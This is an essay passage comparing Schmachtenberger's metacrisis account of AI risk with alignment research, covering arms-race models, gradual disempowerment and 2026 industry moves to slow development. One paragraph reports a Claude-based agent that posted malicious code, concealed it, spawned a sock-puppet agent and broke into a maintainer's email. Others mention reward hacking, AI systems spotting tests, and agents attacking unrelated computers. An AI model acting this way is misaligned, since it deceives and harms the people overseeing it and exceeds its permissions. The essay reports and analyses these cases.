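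Hagens raised the worry about shared knowledge, fearing that fakes would leave people on every side unable to tell what was true. Of these dangers, this is the closest to what Fuller and Beiner founded Rebel Wisdom to address. Isolated cases of such deception soon followed. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Reporters exposed the fake within days. It is harder to tell whether AI has caused the general breakdown Hagens feared, because people were losing trust in the media well before AI could imitate voices.

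Schmachtenberger told Hagens in 2024 that governments had been collecting messages for years, but no agency had enough staff to read them all, whereas AI can. He said old dictatorships couldn't watch every basement, so rebels had somewhere to meet. He added that satellites already photograph the whole Earth every day, and predicted something close to live video of its entire surface.

He also overstated what AI could do with Wi-Fi, saying it could use the signals from an ordinary router to see everything happening in a room. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had shown in 2022 that a model could estimate people's poses from Wi-Fi signals, but it did much worse in rooms that weren't in its training data. Using AI to read intercepted messages is the more immediate danger because it requires no new sensors.

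AI might also give governments economic reasons to centralize control. In 2023 Schmachtenberger considered the hope that AI could track all environmental harm and plan production to account for it. He replied that rival planners would still be caught in multipolar traps, while a single planner would have nobody to check its power. He had described the same two bad outcomes to Rebel Wisdom the year before, but now AI was involved in both. His third attractor would use AI to help large groups deliberate and agree, but he gave no design for it.

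### Less time to respond

Schmachtenberger began the 2023 conversation by describing how fast ChatGPT had spread. He recalled it reaching 100 million users in about six weeks, though the usual estimate is two months. Rival companies rushed to release their own systems, and other businesses built products on them. He argued that by the time anyone understood the harm, too many people would depend on the technology for it to be withdrawn.

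He thought concern about safety could speed up the race. OpenAI began as a non-profit, partly out of fear that Google's DeepMind was too far ahead. Some of its staff left to found Anthropic because they wanted a safer company, and Anthropic then took $300 million from Google to build its own models. By 2024 Schmachtenberger was repeating a joke that the quickest way to increase AI risk is to start an AI safety organisation. He wrongly called OpenAI a wholly owned subsidiary of Microsoft, which was a major investor.

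The European Union's AI Act shows that regulation lags behind AI but could catch up. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still negotiating, so they added rules for general-purpose models. Those rules started to apply in August 2025, by which time companies had released several generations of models. How well institutions keep up therefore depends on how soon a mistake becomes impossible to undo, which became Schmachtenberger's main concern in 2024.

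### Proving safety first

Schmachtenberger told Hagens in July 2024 that developers should have to prove a technology safe before releasing it if there is serious uncertainty and a real chance of irreversible catastrophe. He said of this strict form of the precautionary principle, "If we do not get that, I don't think we make it."

His example of the opposite approach was leaded petrol. Companies put lead in petrol, cars spread it through the air, and legal limits came only after Americans had lost "a billion IQ points". The figure is roughly right, though a little high. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that lead exposure had lowered the combined IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points.

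The history of leaded petrol also supports him. American companies began selling it in 1923, and public-health scientists were warning about it by 1925, but the United States didn't finish banning it for road vehicles until 1996. The companies didn't have to prove it was safe, so for decades everyone else had to prove it was harmful. Governments could still take lead out of petrol eventually, but Schmachtenberger argued that nobody may get the chance to remove AI weapons or worldwide surveillance, because the people who control them could prevent it.

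His proposal is hard to reconcile with his own description of AI. A regulator can ask a drug company to show that a pill is safe at a given dose for a given illness. But if AI can serve any purpose and combine with any other tool, its developers can never test every use. Schmachtenberger had conceded in 2023 that nobody can anticipate every consequence, though he complained that companies use this as an excuse for not trying. Taken literally, his rule would ban any general-purpose system powerful enough to fall under it. A workable version would have to require proof that a system doesn't pose specific dangers, such as helping with biological weapons, and accept some remaining risk.

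He knew that delaying AI also has drawbacks. In 2023 he imagined having a daughter who was dying of cancer and admitted that he wouldn't want to hear about slowing down research that might save her.

Hagens asked who could enforce such a rule when the leading companies consider the risk acceptable. Schmachtenberger answered that whoever is ahead in an arms race has the power to offer the others a real agreement, and that leaders who say they have no choice mostly want to win. He may be right about some of them, but a leader who wants to stop still has to know that the others have stopped, as the example of the two labs showed. Schmachtenberger said that rivals could create enough trust to rule out automated weapons, but he did not explain how they would check each other's compliance.

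### Harris and Vervaeke after 2022

Harris moved from social media to AI in the spring of 2023 with "The AI Dilemma", a talk he gave with Aza Raskin, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology. They described social media as humanity's "first contact" with AI, through systems that choose what people see, and generative AI as the second. Harris still blamed competition for users, but he now relied more on predictions. The talk highlighted a survey of AI researchers in which half of those who answered put the chance of human extinction from uncontrolled AI at 10% or more, although fewer than one in five of those invited had taken part.

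In *Danger, the skAI is falling!*, the American science-fiction writer David Brin (2023) called a talk by the pair one of the best and worst on the subject. He thought they explained the acceleration of AI well but offered "simplistic answers".

Harris also appears in *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary from the 2026 Sundance Film Festival. Sundance Collab's *Beyond the Hype* discusses it and another AI documentary from the festival with their makers. The film follows a father-to-be trying to understand AI, from the existential risks to the creative possibilities, according to Sundance Collab's *Producers Diane Becker and Ted Tremper on Making THE AI DOC*. Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell directed it, so its balance of fear and hope is theirs and may not be Harris's.

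In *Mentoring the Machines*, a series of short books he began publishing in 2023 with the editor Shawn Coyne, Vervaeke instead argued that people should raise intelligent machines somewhat as they raise children, so that the machines come to care about truth and correcting their own mistakes. He still believed that intelligence without wisdom is dangerous, but he now wanted machines as well as people to become wise. This would require machines that can care about something, and nobody knows how to build such a machine or how to tell it from one that only talks as if it cared.

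## How does this differ from AI alignment thinking, and does it hold up?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Many alignment researchers fear the same disasters as Schmachtenberger, but they look for the fault in the AI system and the way engineers trained it, while he is more concerned with the companies and governments that decide what to use it for. Fuller published Schmachtenberger's argument, but he isn't known to have compared it with alignment research.

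### A misaligned machine or a misaligned company?

Paul Christiano, an American researcher, helped invent a standard way of making chatbots helpful, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton hosts. Field (2026) reports in *‘Sock puppets’* that he and Hinton both think the method is only a temporary fix, because it rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping people. A model that scores well has usually helped, but not when it can get the score more easily without doing the work.

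Christiano's example was an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) based on Anthropic's Claude. The UK AI Security Institute had evaluated it earlier in the year. To complete a challenge, the agent posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. When a human maintainer stood in its way, it hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user who supported the change, and broke into the maintainer's email. A lab with no competitors could have trained that agent. Testing may not catch such behaviour, because AI systems can notice a test and adjust to it, as Christiano said in a lecture described in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026).

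Schmachtenberger sees the same fault in whole economies, where a company that maximises profit also chases a score that only partly matches what people want. The comparison is useful up to a point, but a company consists of people who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist, and voters can change the laws it works under.

Solving the technical alignment problem would leave most of the problem Schmachtenberger describes in place and could make parts of it worse. If every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted, an oil company would find more oil, and a police state would read more private messages. Rival firms might even adopt AI faster, because a reliable tool is more useful.

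Alignment researchers can reply that alignment would still prevent the outcome that is hardest to reverse, an AI takeover, because people who still control their AI systems can reform their institutions later. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and that people would be as unable to stop them as one person facing the US military. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him putting the chance of this within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

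If a lab had no rivals, much of the danger should disappear on Schmachtenberger's account, because nobody would be forcing it to hurry. But Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, according to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's summary of their interview, *Paul Christiano* (2026). The lab would still have to find a method that works, though it would have more time to do so. And when labs do compete, one that finds such a method can't make the others use it.

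The remedies differ mainly in scope. Alignment researchers want better training methods, better tests and laws that make companies use them. Schmachtenberger wants to change the incentives and institutions that make a dangerous race profitable. A law against releasing untested models partly serves both aims, but he would expect competitors to find another dangerous technology to race to build.

### What the two schools share

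Alexander wrote "Meditations on Moloch" as a member of the rationalist community, a network of people interested in clear reasoning, many of whom feared superintelligent AI. He ended with a remedy that Schmachtenberger rejects, which was to defeat Moloch through AI alignment. Alexander doubted that people could keep escaping one trap after another forever. He hoped that somebody would build a superintelligence with human values, which he called a gardener, powerful enough to end destructive competition permanently.

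Schmachtenberger's caution about a single ruling AI, such as Alexander's gardener, is reasonable. Somebody would have to choose which human values it served, and rival teams would race to make that choice. But Alexander at least explained what would stop the competition, whereas Schmachtenberger's third attractor still has no design.

Alignment researchers had studied the race itself before Alexander's essay. "Racing to the Precipice" (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. The model also includes "enmity", a measure of how much each team dislikes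 a rival winning. It ranges from 0, where a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's best level of safety is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's best safety level is only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If it were any more careful, its rival could overtake it by taking fewer precautions. Reducing the enmity to 0.4 raises the leader's safety level to 0.5, because the rival has less reason to risk disaster in order to win.

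Extra teams generally increase the danger and, more surprisingly, so does knowing how capable each team is. Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the average chance rises to 67%. A team that knows it is far ahead has less reason to cut safety, but two teams that know they are almost level cut it to nearly nothing.

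The model leaves out a great deal. It has one race and one winner, and it assumes that safety brings no commercial benefit, although a real company can lose customers by selling a dangerous product. Still, its mathematics can represent the greater trust and wisdom that Schmachtenberger hopes for. In the model, rivals who hate each other less can be more careful, even if neither becomes better at engineering.

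In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues came closer still to the idea of the metacrisis. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI does these jobs better and more cheaply, that dependence disappears. A government funded by taxes on AI companies can ignore its citizens, much as some governments with large oil revenues do. Companies that keep humans in charge lose out to those that don't. These changes also reinforce one another, because rich AI companies can influence the law while AI-generated media influence voters. People could permanently lose control without a sudden takeover or any single AI system rebelling.

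This also weakens the comforting difference between companies and machines, since a company that no longer needs employees has nobody who can refuse an order. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI replacing people, not on AI, climate change and political breakdown sharing a cause. Economists can look for early signs of that replacement, such as a falling share of national income going to wages.

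Some leaders of AI companies also worry that technology is outpacing wisdom. In an essay quoted by Quartz, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, doubted whether society's systems "possess the maturity to wield" the power AI will bring. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. One can agree with him that institutions are slow without believing in a metacrisis.

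### Three objections

Effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited time and money, often compare problems by their size, how neglected they are and how easy they are to solve. The metacrisis is enormous and few people work on it, but it is too vague for anyone to know what would count as progress. Proposed remedies range from citizens' assemblies to meditation. Treating every danger as a symptom of the same underlying problem also makes it harder to say which danger matters most, and five problems are less likely to share one solution than to have a separate solution each.

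Sympathisers reply that fixing dangers one at a time will never end if the same incentives keep producing new ones. They add that AI may take longer to arrive than its developers expect, so some people should work on slower changes. Those are good reasons for a few people to study the metacrisis, but they don't help anyone decide how many. That depends heavily on timing. Christiano told Patel there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. If he is even roughly right, education reform would come too late to affect how companies build it.

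A second objection is that believers assert a shared root cause without showing that it exists. The Civilization Research Institute's *Reality Check* (2025) tries to provide some of the missing evidence. It reviews efforts to deal with pollution, climate change, nuclear weapons, drugs and the loss of wildlife, and concludes that the standard methods of reform fail and are "themselves primary causes of the metacrisis".

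Their evidence doesn't support such a broad conclusion. They compare today's nuclear arsenal with the one at the start of the Cold War, which hides the steep fall in warheads since the mid-1980s. They mention campaigns against ozone-depleting chemicals, but treat the rise in total pollution as proof of failure, even though the Montreal Protocol succeeded. They also rarely estimate how much worse things would have been without the reforms. Even if every reform had failed, drug policy and fishing limits could have failed for different reasons.

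A defender could make a narrower claim, that reform tends to fail when cheating brings an advantage and nobody can catch the cheats. That would explain why the ozone treaty worked, and AI may well be a case where reform is likely to fail. But this claim covers only one kind of competition, and it is much easier to defend than the claim that all the world's crises have a common origin.

The objection that sensemaking rewards people for sounding deep applies most directly to Rebel Wisdom. Chris Kavanagh and Matthew Browne, academics who host *Decoding the Gurus*, a podcast that criticises popular online thinkers, analysed a Rebel Wisdom film in their episode *Daniel Schmachtenberger, Jamie Wheal & Jordan Hall*. In the film, those three guests spent 2 hours and 40 minutes discussing what sensemaking is. Kavanagh and Browne compared defining it to stapling a jellyfish to a wall. That difficulty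 matters because nobody can refute a claim without knowing what it means, and listeners may mistake their own confusion for the speaker's depth.

Fuller gave a critic of his guests a hearing when he interviewed Kavanagh in March 2022. Those guests could fairly reply that most specialised fields, including effective altruism, sound strange to newcomers, and that mocking a style doesn't refute an argument. A better test is whether the argument still makes sense when restated in ordinary words. The multipolar trap easily does, but the talk of egregores doesn't. The platform also had an incentive to host conversations that make people feel they have glimpsed something important, because that feeling brings them back whether or not what they heard is true.

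People can believe that society is in danger of collapse without rejecting AI. Jem Bendell, a British writer who has predicted societal collapse since 2018, made this case in *After the Alarm* (2025). He had used AI to compare operations for his kitten's injured knee and to build a chatbot based on his book, and he noted that activists use it to investigate pollution and corruption. He grouped AI's risks under environmental, consumer, societal, existential and governance safety. The governance category mainly concerned whether companies can escape liability for the harm their systems do.

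Bendell advised campaigning groups to run the open-source Chinese model DeepSeek on servers they control. He cited an estimate that it used 2% to 10% as much energy as the main American systems. Running the model themselves would give the groups more control over privacy and make them less dependent on large companies. It would do less about the wider race, since cheaper AI encourages more use and freely available models give more people dangerous abilities. But Bendell was right that commercial pressures are "not forces of nature", and the events of 2026 are a partial test of how far people can resist them.

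### Racing and slowing down in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to unilaterally pause AI development, as the theory of the multipolar trap would predict. The decision was especially telling because Anthropic's founders had wanted a safer company. But a company that simply wanted more money would have done the same, and Anthropic could still slow down later.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The letter fits Schmachtenberger's diagnosis, because people caught in a trap would likely ask for outside help. It also counts against the idea that coordination is hopeless, because many of the people in the race wanted a way to stop, although most of them had no power over their companies'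 plans.

Their employers joined in on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the growth of their models' abilities because AI was increasingly speeding up the development of AI, and because a swarm of agents in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face had attacked computers unrelated to their task. A few days before Amodei's call, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives", The Times of Israel reported in *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals Altman*.

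Within nine hours, Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had endorsed the general idea. Their public agreement is hard to reconcile with the belief that rivals can never cooperate, but it required very little of them. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, noted that they had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant. The investor David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing makes the dangers worse, but observed that Anthropic was currently winning. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in a slowdown that preserves its position, which is a good reason to let regulators set the pace.

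Amodei's most practical proposal was to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so they could check whether a company was keeping its safety promises. Anthropic committed to this and has since begun working with such evaluators. The two labs in the example lacked this kind of inspection. However, "Racing to the Precipice" suggests that evaluators should tell rivals whether a company is being careful, but not how close it is to overtaking them.

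At the end of November, Anthropic did part of what Sacks had dared it to do. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work (Rojas, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, 2026). No particular incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, 2026). That is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

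These steps disprove the strongest version of the race argument, in which no competitor can ever slow down alone. They still fit the 2013 model, because a leader can give up some of its lead for safety. Parekh reports that the company's shares were up about 8% in early trading, so investors didn't react badly at first, but one morning's trading is weak evidence of how they would react to a year-long delay.

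In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also argued that competition can improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that attract staff or customers, but less likely to work for a long delay. Amodei still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

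His main reason is China. He wrote in September that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. This is close to the rule in "Racing to the Precipice", where the leader's safety depends on its lead. Christiano is less confident that American companies can protect that lead. He told Patel that their security was too weak to stop others stealing a powerful system or the methods for building it, so a company that delayed release might gain no time. He wants the labs to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can keep those secrets.

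The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a hotline for reporting incidents. The hotline could stop either government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what anyone builds or allow inspections. Amodei welcomed the hotline and also wants the United States to keep its export controls. Under the 2013 model, those controls may make caution easier by lengthening America's lead, but they may also make it harder by increasing the enmity between the two countries.
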